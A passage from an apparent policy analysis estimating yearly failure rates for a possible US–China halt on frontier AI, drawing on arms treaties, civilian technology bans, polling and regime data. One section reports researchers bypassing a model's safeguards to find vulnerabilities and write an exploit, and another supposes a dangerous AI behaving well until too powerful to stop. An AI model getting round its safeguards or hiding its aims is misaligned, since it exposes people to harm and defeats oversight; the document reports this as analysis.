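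| INF Treaty (medium-range land-based missiles) | Rival limit | June 1988 | Aug 2019 | 31.2 | The US left, citing a Russian missile |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) | Rival limit | Nov 1992 | Dec 2007 | 15.1 | Russia suspended it |
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | Rival limit | Dec 1994 | Dec 2009 | 15.0 | Expired |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | Rival limit | Jan 2002 | Nov 2020 | 18.9 | The US left, citing Russian limits on flights |
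| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | Rival limit | Feb 2011 | Feb 2026 | 15.0 | Expired |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Ban | March 1970 | In force | 56.8 | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban | March 1975 | In force | 51.7 | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban | April 1997 | In force | 29.6 | Syria broke it |
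| Ottawa mine ban | Ban | March 1999 | In force | 27.8 | Five members left in 2025–26 |

### Two rates from twelve agreements

The eight rival limits lasted a combined 141 years and all of them have ended, so they ended at a rate of 8/141, or 5.7% a year. The four bans have lasted a combined 166 years and none has ended, so their rate is zero.

Eight endings in 141 treaty-years are few to estimate from, so the usual 95% range for the annual rate is wide, from 2.5% to 11%. At 2.5%, one would expect 3.5 endings, and eight or more would occur by chance about one time in forty. At 11%, one would expect about sixteen, and eight or fewer would be just as unlikely. For the bans, the best fit is zero, but that is hardly a believable forecast, because even at 1.8% a year there would be a 5% chance of seeing no endings in 166 years.

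The rate also depends on how treaties are counted. START I, New START and a thin treaty called SORT, in force from 2003 to 2011, overlapped, so the US and Russia had at least one treaty on strategic weapons in force from December 1994 to February 2026. Counting the three as one regime that lasted 31 years and ended once lowers the rate for rival limits to 4.9%. According to *After New START* (2026), New START's expiry left the two countries without binding limits on their strategic forces for the first time since the early 1970s. That is right only if the ABM Treaty counts, because no binding ceiling on offensive weapons was in force between 1977 and 1994. Including the ABM Treaty in the regime as well lowers the rate to 4.5%.

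Merging treaties in this way probably overstates how long an AI halt would last. SORT had no inspections, so when START I expired, American and Russian inspections stopped for more than a year until New START took effect. This did no serious harm, because neither country could have built a thousand missiles in a year without satellites detecting them. A year without data centre inspections would be more worrying.

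A bigger problem is that the list includes no limit between rivals that has lasted, partly because people write histories of the treaties that collapsed. The five recognised nuclear powers have carried out no acknowledged nuclear tests since July 1996, although no treaty in force requires this. Adding those thirty years lowers the rate to 4.1%. Also adding the 1963 treaty that moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, which is still in force, lowers it to 3.0%, but that treaty was much easier to keep because it let all three countries go on testing.

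| Counting rule | Endings | Treaty-years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival limits, each treaty separate | 8 | 141 | 5.7% |
| START I, SORT and New START as one regime | 7 | 142 | 4.9% |
| The same, plus the testing halt since 1996 | 7 | 173 | 4.1% |
| The same, plus the 1963 test treaty | 7 | 236 | 3.0% |
| Bans, as they stand in law | 0 | 166 | 0% (up to 1.8%) |
| Bans, with the Soviet programme as an ending | 1 | 114 | 0.9% |
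| Bans, with any member's exit or proven breach as an ending | 4 | at most 166 | at least 2.4% |

The rival limits also fit a constant rate rather badly. At 5.7% a year, about half of them should have failed within eleven years, but only the test moratorium did. Counting the eight separately again, one ended in the 73 treaty-years that fell within their first ten years, a rate of 1.4% a year. The other seven ended in the 68 treaty-years after that, or 10% a year. International organisations, by contrast, are most likely to end when they are young. One reason for the difference is that governments often sign arms treaties for a fixed term, which makes an early ending less likely and forces a decision later (START I ran for fifteen years, and New START for ten with an option of five more). Another is that treaties that fail very early, such as START II, signed in 1993, tend never to take effect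 and so are not counted.

If this pattern is real, it improves the odds for Plan A, whose agreement needs to last eleven years, and worsens them for a halt that needs to last thirty. If the risk of ending is 1.4% a year for the first decade and 10% a year after that, a halt has a 79% chance of lasting eleven years and an 11% chance of lasting thirty. But eight cases are too few to establish the pattern with any confidence, and several of them ended close together, at thirteen to fifteen years, because of how diplomats happened to write the terms.

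### Why rivals gave up their treaties

Most of these agreements ended for several reasons, so any classification is partly subjective. A reasonable one attributes three endings to shifts in power (Washington, CFE, New START), two to alleged cheating (INF, Open Skies), one to new technology (ABM) and one to expiry (START I). The test moratorium fits none of these categories and deserves separate treatment because it is the only agreement that ended in something like a breakout.

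The Washington treaty fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. By 1934 Japan's government would no longer accept the smaller share. The CFE Treaty gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal ceilings on tanks, artillery and aircraft, which made little sense once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and its members had begun joining NATO. Both treaties set limits that reflected the balance of power at the time, and that balance later changed.

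New START formally expired, but it belongs with the treaties that governments chose to end, since governments can usually replace a treaty they still want. The US and Russia had each accepted a cap of 1,550 deployed warheads. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. The US never formally answered, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary for arms control, complained that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and wanted any new deal to address China's growing stockpile as well. China refused to negotiate, saying the two larger powers should cut first. In February 2026 Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay under the old limits as long as the US did, so both countries may keep to them for a while after the treaty's expiry.

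China hadn't signed the deal, but its growth made the deal less attractive to one of the two states that had. China's medium-range missiles, which the INF Treaty didn't cover, had a similar effect on American opinion of that treaty. If a third country's AI developers were catching up, that could weaken American and Chinese support for a halt between the two countries in the same way.

Cheating, or the accusation of it, did less damage to these treaties than one might expect. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and tore the radar down, and the treaty lasted until 2002. The US publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but didn't leave until 2019, under a different president. A violation seems to end a treaty mainly when the other side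 already wanted to leave. A five-year delay between accusation and response was tolerable for a medium-range missile, but it would be a serious weakness in a halt on AI, because an AI might improve itself in the meantime or decide the contest between the two countries.

Only the ABM Treaty ended mainly because of new technology. The treaty forbade the defences that the US wanted to build against missiles from countries such as North Korea, and the US interceptors were still largely unproven when the country withdrew. A change of government was also involved, because President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in his first year in office. President Trump decided to leave both the INF and the Open Skies treaties, which he had inherited. A new president can also save a treaty, as Joe Biden did by agreeing to extend New START about two weeks after taking office, days before it would have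 expired.

A party that plans to leave an agreement gets a head start, even if it leaves openly, as happened with the nuclear test moratorium. This was an informal understanding with no inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while their diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the US free to resume, though it didn't do so then. France, which had made no commitment to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during the talks and a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. Its scientists had prepared the series in secret. The US carried out an underground test within two weeks but didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April.

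Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight treaties on arms and the environment and found that none sets out conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. None of the eight ended because it had achieved its purpose, so there are no planned endings to exclude from the count. START I comes close, since negotiators were already working on its replacement when it ended.

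### Bans that outlive their violations

The four bans look far more durable, but members have broken or left every one. The worst of these cases is also the most relevant to AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it in 1972, and at about the same time began a huge expansion of its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that pretended to do civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western intelligence services had suspicions but didn't grasp the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir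 Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The convention remained legally in force, but it effectively failed on the day it took effect, because a key party was already building what it banned. Counting it as a failure from that day removes all its years from the total and adds one ending, which gives the bans a rate of 1/114, or 0.9% a year. Dating the failure from Yeltsin's admission instead gives 0.8%. The convention had no inspectors, so a better-designed halt might do better. Still, it took seventeen years and a defector to expose a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

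The Biological Weapons Convention survived partly because the Soviet Union's cheating had so little effect. Biological weapons are hard to use and may harm whoever releases them, and the West had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Other governments could therefore keep to the treaty without much danger during the seventeen years that the Soviet Union violated it. If a country spent that long on a secret programme to build superintelligence, the others might not find out in time to carry on as before.

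North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. It joined in 1985. After inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration, it gave three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was lifting the suspension and would leave a day later, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has had no visible effect on North Korea's weapons programme. Iran may also withdraw. Members of its parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By late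 November several drafts were waiting for a decision from the country's leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspectorate of the four. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a large stockpile for destruction. Investigators for the United Nations and the convention's own organisation later found that, after joining, Syrian forces had used chlorine and then the nerve agent sarin.

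The mine ban treaty lost members when some of them came to expect that they would need mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be members on 27 December 2025, with Finland due to follow on 10 January and Poland on 20 February, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. They gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine, which can't legally leave in the middle of a war, says it has "suspended" the treaty instead. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow suspension, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). More than 160 countries remain, but few of them share a border with Russia. Neither Russia nor the US ever joined, so the ban held for a quarter of a century among states that mostly didn't expect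 to need mines.

If any member's exit or proven breach counted as the end of a ban, all four bans would have failed, and the rate would be at least 4/166, or 2.4% a year. It would be higher because the years after each breach would drop out of the total. That standard is too strict for a halt in which only the US and China are close to the frontier, but it becomes more appropriate as the cost of catching up falls.

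### The testing halt that still holds

The current halt on nuclear tests is the closest existing parallel to a halt on AI, since it depends on a few rivals each choosing not to do something they all know how to do. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the US and China, haven't ratified it. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball counts 188 signatures and says that no state is openly violating the treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US now accuses Russia and China of very small secret tests, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing, although he took no active steps to do so in the first eight months of 2026.

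Nobody outside the three governments can settle the accusation, because the treaty's on-site inspections can begin only once it is in force. A country can also muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported that the US recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what its sensors would detect from such a test. If China did test in 2020, as the US alleges, the halt lasted 24 years and then failed without anyone else knowing. In that case, the rate for rival limits would rise from 4.1% back to 4.8%.

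A very small nuclear test would make little difference to the nuclear balance, so the halt on testing can survive suspicion that a country has secretly conducted one. But suspicion alone might end a halt on AI if each government believed that falling a year behind could mean losing everything.

### What inspectors may see

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a workable deal needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers either side. Inspectors who count a country's missiles also learn where the missiles are, and an enemy could use that knowledge in an attack. If one side needs more openness to be convinced than the other can safely allow, both will keep arming, even though both would prefer the limit. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in rivalries between the two world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq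 after 1991. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because what they saw could help the US attack the regime.

The argument is mainly about why states sign so few arms treaties, but it also bears on how treaties end. When relations get worse, governments tolerate less openness, so inspections tend to stop before the limits do. Russia stopped admitting New START inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, while saying it would stay under the caps. The argument also implies that the treaties states did sign were unusually easy to verify. The Cold War treaties limited things like silos and submarines, which satellites could count without anyone's permission. States often signed no treaty on weapons that had to be counted up close.

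It is unclear whether governments could verify a halt on AI without revealing too much to each other. Large data centres are visible from space, and an inspector can count the chips inside without learning what they compute. But inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing, and the same chips may be doing work for a bank, a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency. An adversary could also use a list of every large data centre to choose targets. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, that exposure could prevent the deal, or end it the first time the two governments seriously feared war.

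In a comparison of 22 European agreements on conventional arms made between 1919 and 2015, 13 were rated successes, 5 partial successes and 4 failures, based on how long each lasted, whether it still operates, and whether its members went to war. Failure was associated with great-power rivalry combined with national limits (caps on a whole country's forces) in agreements that had no demilitarised zone and no independent body to run them. Four agreements fit that description, with scores from 0 for failure to 1 for success: the London naval treaties (0), the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 (0), INF (0.6) and CFE (0.4). Rivalry by itself predicted little, since great-power rivals also made many of the agreements that lasted.

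A cap on training compute agreed by the US and China would be a national limit between great-power rivals. Successful agreements between such rivals mostly protected one place, such as the Åland Islands or the Turkish Straits, but people can develop AI anywhere with enough chips and power. MIRI's technical body might help by supplying the independent inspectors that the four failures lacked. But the only cases that combine great-power rivalry, national limits and a strong outside body are the settlements that the winners of the two world wars imposed on the losers. The settlement after 1918 collapsed and the one after 1945 held, but no two equal powers have tried this combination. Four failures, two of which are already in the table of treaties above, also provide little independent confirmation.

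### Which kind a halt would resemble

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was expected to fail within a few decades but has lasted 56 years. It has lasted mostly because of countries that agreed not to get the bomb, and many of them could rely on an American or Soviet guarantee. The treaty let the US and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons, and they built tens of thousands more after it took effect. As a precedent, it suggests that two leading powers could keep other countries away from superintelligence for a long time, but it provides very little evidence about whether the two would hold back themselves. People who think a halt could last tend to cite the treaty as support, which is the most common mistake made with the arms control record.

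In most of the ways that seem to matter, a halt between the US and China would resemble past limits between rival leading powers. It would have two key parties, it would restrict something that both are spending heavily to get, and a change in their relative strength could make either regret it. It may be a harder case than any on the list, because the US and China have never had a treaty limiting each other's weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they last held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and that China then declined to continue because the US was selling arms to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026 the two agreed with Russia in Shenzhen to start a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they didn't lay out any steps towards limits. A quarrel over Taiwan could interrupt talks about AI just as easily.

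A halt might last as long as the weapons bans if both governments really believed that a superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. The US gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, because its military saw little use for them, and a superintelligence that killed its makers would be even less useful. But both governments would have to keep believing in the danger. The Soviet Union presumably heard the same arguments about biological weapons and drew a different conclusion. Governments that think superintelligence is dangerous but that the race to build it can be won will treat a halt like an arms limit between rivals.

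Concern for their reputations may not keep great powers in an AI agreement, either. Finke expects reputation to be their main reason to comply if they cannot switch off each other's chips, but Schmidt's evidence on treaty exits suggests that leaving a treaty damages a state's reputation only modestly.

About 5% of limits between rivals end each year, compared with about 0.5% of near-universal bans, after rounding to allow for different ways of counting. Weighting the limits three times as heavily as the bans gives an average of roughly 4%. These weights are a judgement, and someone who thinks AI is more dangerous, or that governments are better able to see the danger, would give the bans more weight. Based on this evidence, the estimate for a halt agreed between rivals is 4% a year, with a range of 2% to 8%.

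## How long pauses and bans on technologies have held

Only governments buy missiles, but companies sell advanced AI and people like using it, so an arms treaty is a poor guide to how long a society will forgo it. Scientists and governments have also held back several civilian activities that some people found useful or profitable, and most of those restraints have a clear start and end.

### Two pauses that ended on purpose

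In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One worry was that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The pause ended after seven months, in February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume nearly all the work under containment rules matched to the risk of each experiment.

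The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments held because only a small number of laboratories could do the work, nearly all of them depended on public grants, and nobody had a product to sell yet. No accident followed, the fear faded quickly, and by the early 1980s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had exempted most such experiments from the strict guidelines it issued in 1976.

Gain-of-function research alters a virus to make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn what a natural strain might do. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten continue, and it did not bind private or foreign laboratories. In December 2017, after 38 months, officials replaced it with case-by-case review. In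 May 2025, after the Covid pandemic had revived concern about this research, President Trump ordered a new funding pause.

Both pauses ended as planned, once people had safety rules they could accept. Berg's colleagues agreed on rules within months because microbiologists already knew a good deal about containing bacteria. Nobody has comparable knowledge about containing superintelligence, and a halt on AI would have to last until somebody did.

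### Bans that few people wanted to break

Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Nineteen European countries signed a ban on human cloning in January 1998, and dozens of countries have since passed laws against it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced a verified human clone in nearly thirty years, although a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. Most people find human cloning repugnant, it is risky for the child, and hardly anyone would pay for it.

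The ban on heritable gene editing (changing an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants would inherit) held for a much shorter time once such editing became technically feasible. Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden it since 2003, and researchers first edited human embryos in 2015, without implanting them. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans or the pregnancy and hadn't publicly objected. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime.

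The ban on creating gene-edited children recovered after it was broken, because the three children born gave nobody a lasting advantage. No other scientist has announced the birth of a gene-edited child, though American startups began raising money in 2025 to research embryo editing. By contrast, if a small team secretly trained a superintelligence, governments might have no chance to tighten the law afterwards.

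The whaling moratorium took effect in 1986 and required more of its members. Norway formally objected, which exempted it. It paused its commercial hunt anyway, then resumed it in 1993. Iceland resumed in 2006. Japan dropped its objection under American pressure over fishing rights, but kept killing whales under scientific research permits and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014. Japan then issued itself new permits, and left the whaling commission in 2019.

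The moratorium still saved a great many whales, but falling demand helped. The Japanese ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and only a few thousand by the 2010s. Because the market was so small, a few defectors did limited damage. But demand for AI is growing, and one defector could end a halt.

### Bans that became expensive

Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. In 2010 a conservative-led government under Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. Days after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. Parliament voted that summer to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Operators shut the last three on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off most of Germany's gas.

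Most Germans had backed the exit from nuclear power in 2011, but in a poll for the broadcaster ARD in the month of the last closures, 59% called it wrong. Germany had had no reactor accident in the meantime to renew the fear, while people could see the price of electricity on their bills. The closures went ahead anyway. The policy had a party devoted to it, and operators had spent a decade running down staff, fuel orders and licences. Once operators start dismantling a reactor, a new government can't easily restart it. A halt on AI would lack that protection if the chips were kept intact in guarded data centres.

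Other countries abandoned plans to phase out nuclear power. In 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Sweden decided to close its reactors by 2010. It closed two, and in 2010 its parliament voted to allow replacements for the rest. Belgium legislated a phase-out in 2003, postponed several of the closures, and repealed the law in May 2025.

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998, amid public anger over mad cow disease and other food scandals. The freeze lasted five and a half years. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization in 2003, and approvals resumed in May 2004 under new labelling rules. Since 2015, EU members have been able to ban growing these crops on their own territory, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop,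 a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

Europe's restraint on genetically modified crops has lasted partly because Europeans lose little by it. Shoppers see no benefit from insect-resistant maize, and livestock farmers can import modified soya from the Americas. The rules have begun to loosen where the disadvantages have become easier to see. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from them, in part to help farmers cope with drought and keep up with foreign competitors.

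### Eighteen days in June 2026

The closest any government has come to halting a frontier AI company was a US order that restricted who could use two models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Officials did not explain their security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

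The order didn't require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality, as it explained in a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

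The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity. It is less clear which of these changes persuaded the Commerce Department. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic met the concern about foreign nationals. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke of strengthening "America's leadership in AI". Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

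A government can evidently take a leading model away from its users within hours. But the order, as Anthropic described it, didn't limit training of the next one. It applied to one company in one country, and a software fix did much to end it. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often a halt on development would fail.

### Accidents as a source of support

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne advise people who want a lasting ban to be ready to use AI accidents to win it. They say an accident is most likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI plainly caused it, and nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. The Fable 5 episode did not meet the last condition.

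Some people cite reactor accidents as precedents for a halt on advanced AI. Fukushima shows how quickly a frightened public can move a government. After the accident, German chancellor Angela Merkel reversed her months-old policy of extending the lives of the country's reactors. But in Sweden, public fear of nuclear power after Three Mile Island faded while the country's reactors were still running. In 2024 the owner of the Three Mile Island plant agreed to restart its undamaged reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres.

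A successful halt would weaken this kind of support faster than an unsuccessful one. If nobody builds more dangerous systems, there will be no accidents from them, and after fifteen years many voters will know the danger only as something experts once predicted. The losses from the halt are easier to picture. Someone whose daughter has an incurable disease will hear that a stronger AI might have found the cure, and nobody will be able to disprove it. Most proposals would let companies keep selling existing AI, so smaller accidents would continue, but companies could present each one as a fault they had since fixed.

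In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred make that point about accidents in general. They add that the accident would have to be alarming enough to unite governments without doing irreparable damage, and that it might never come, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They also doubt that it is ethical to let serious harm become more likely in order to win support for a ban. In a published reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they never proposed causing accidents, only working hard to use those that happen to bring about policy.

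Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that some risks build up without warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, and for years nothing went badly wrong, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Small failures therefore didn't lead to stricter rules. She also argues that because each new AI system adds only a little risk and brings real benefits, a politician who judges one decision at a time will approve it, even if the whole series is reckless. A regulator who reasoned the same way could dismantle a halt by granting one sensible exemption after another. Belgium postponed its reactor closures in roughly this way before repealing the law that required them.

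### Anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred would instead use anger about automation to win support for a ban. If AI replaces workers quickly, they argue, the losses will be hard to dismiss as a glitch. Unions would have a reason to campaign, and so might small businesses facing ruin. They expect labour movements to coordinate across borders more effectively than a small elite of AI safety organisations could. They conclude that people who want a ban should, for now, tolerate or even speed up automation, because workers need to feel the harm before they will organise.

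They concede that mass unemployment might instead bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make international cooperation harder, or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Unions that enforced a ban for decades might also come to distrust alignment research, fearing that it would bring AI back, and the halt would then last without getting any closer to its purpose.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently banning automation in any field. Unrest has usually only delayed it. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, failed to stop automation. Unrest also tends to stay within a country's borders, and angry American workers have little influence on Chinese AI policy. China doesn't allow independent unions, which makes a similar movement there even less likely. The more a country automates,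 the harder it is to reverse course, so the fast automation that Sterri and Skjelbred would tolerate might make a ban less feasible.

Cappelen and colleagues offer one exception, a 1949 New Jersey law, still in force, that forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They attribute the law to worries about automation, though the state's official reason was fire safety. Oregon adopted a similar rule in 1951 and lifted it in 2023. Such long bans on a convenience suggest that a restraint can last when it suits an organised group and burdens everyone else very little, but a halt on AI would be a far greater burden.

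Anger over job losses could last longer than fear of accidents if existing AI kept replacing people during a halt. But workers would be angry about the AI already in use, and stopping the development of stronger systems wouldn't give them their jobs back. Sterri and Skjelbred also say that gradual automation fails to mobilise people, because workers find new jobs, accept concessions or blame themselves. A halt would make automation more gradual, so by their reasoning it would weaken the movement that had won it, much as a halt without accidents would weaken the fear.

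### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans are worried about both losing control of AI and losing jobs to it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports these two findings. So the poll gives no reason to think that fear for jobs is much more widespread than fear of losing control. Only about half gave the same importance to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

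CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. There is more support for stopping superintelligence specifically. Over half of US voters oppose companies building it, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. A halt that left today's AI on sale could perhaps satisfy both groups, as long as voters continued to see a difference between the next model and a superintelligence.

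American support for pausing AI has been fairly stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling from 2023 in which about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause. The questions in different polls vary too much for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that concern faded over three years. However, AI advanced quickly throughout that time and kept giving people new reasons to worry. Nobody has polled a country several years into a halt, when people would have fewer new reasons to worry and would see more clearly what they were giving up. Germany's nuclear exit is a closer test, and support for it fell from a majority to a minority within twelve years. American polls also don't measure opinion in China, the other key party.

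### A yearly rate for civilian restraints

A restraint counts as failed in the table if a government reversed or weakened it without first making the activity safer, or if somebody in a leading country openly did what it forbade. The table includes Sweden and Belgium so that Germany, the most famous case, isn't the only example of a nuclear power phase-out.

| Restraint | In force | Years | Outcome |
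|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | 1974–1975 | 0.6 | Planned ending |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | 2014–2017 | 3.2 | Planned ending |
| Human cloning bans | 1998– | 28.9 | Still in force |
| Heritable gene editing ban (China) | 2003–2018 | 15.1 | He Jiankui broke it |
| Whaling moratorium | 1986–1993 | 7 | Norway resumed |
| German nuclear exit, first law | 2002–2010 | 8.6 | New government weakened it |
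| German nuclear exit, second law | 2011– | 15.3 | Still in force |
| Swedish nuclear exit | 1980–2010 | 30 | Parliament reversed it |
| Belgian nuclear exit | 2003–2025 | 22.3 | Parliament repealed it |
| EU freeze on new modified crops | 1998–2004 | 5.6 | Approvals resumed under trade pressure |
| EU national cultivation bans | 2015– | 11.7 | Still in force |

That makes six failures in 148 years, or 4.1% a year. With so few failures, the 95% range is wide, from 1.5% to 9%. A more lenient count would date the whaling failure from Japan's exit in 2019 and treat the gene editing ban as having held despite He Jiankui's experiment. That gives five failures in 183 years, or 2.7% a year.

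The failure rate hardly rises as restraints age, which suggests that fading support isn't the main danger. Three of the failures came in the combined 85 years that restraints spent in their first decade (3.5% a year), and three came in the 63 years after that (4.7%), a difference that could easily be chance. Laws often outlast the enthusiasm that produced them because somebody has to take the trouble to repeal them.

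The most common mistake in reading this record is to count years when hardly anybody wanted to do the forbidden thing. People make this mistake when they cite human cloning as proof that humanity can renounce a technology. The nuclear exits also include many such years, since Sweden forced no reactor to close until 1999 and Belgium's first deadlines fell in 2015. If we leave out cloning and count Sweden from 1999, Belgium from 2015, and gene editing from 2015, when researchers first edited human embryos, we are left with the same six failures in about 76 years, a failure rate of about 8% a year.

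A halt on AI would cost companies money from its first day, which favours the higher figure. But a single parliament could undo most of these restraints, while ending a treaty might take a little longer and attract more notice, which favours a lower one. The estimate uses a 5% chance each year that a civilian restraint ends, with a range of 2.5% to 8%.

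## How long autocratic governments last

Parliaments in Sweden and Belgium reversed their decisions to phase out nuclear power after the public's fear of reactors had faded. China's leaders don't answer to a parliament like these, and a halt agreed between the United States and China would need those leaders' consent for as long as it lasted. It would probably also need the consent of other autocracies rich enough to buy large numbers of chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If a single power enforced the halt instead, it would probably be an autocracy too. Even if it were democratic at home, it would be an autocracy to most of the world, which could neither vote it out nor refuse its demands.

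Political scientists who study how often governments fall distinguish a regime from its leader and from the state. A *regime* is the set of rules, written or unwritten, that determine who can become leader and what keeps a leader in power. China has had the same regime since 1949 because all its leaders, from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping, have come from the top of the Communist Party. Iran remained the same state after its 1979 revolution, but its regime changed because clerics replaced the monarch.

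### Parties, monarchs, strongmen and juntas

The most widely used data come from *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, which identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It counts a regime as ended when its opponents win an election and take office, when somebody overthrows it and governs by different rules, or when its rulers change the rules so much that power passes to another group.

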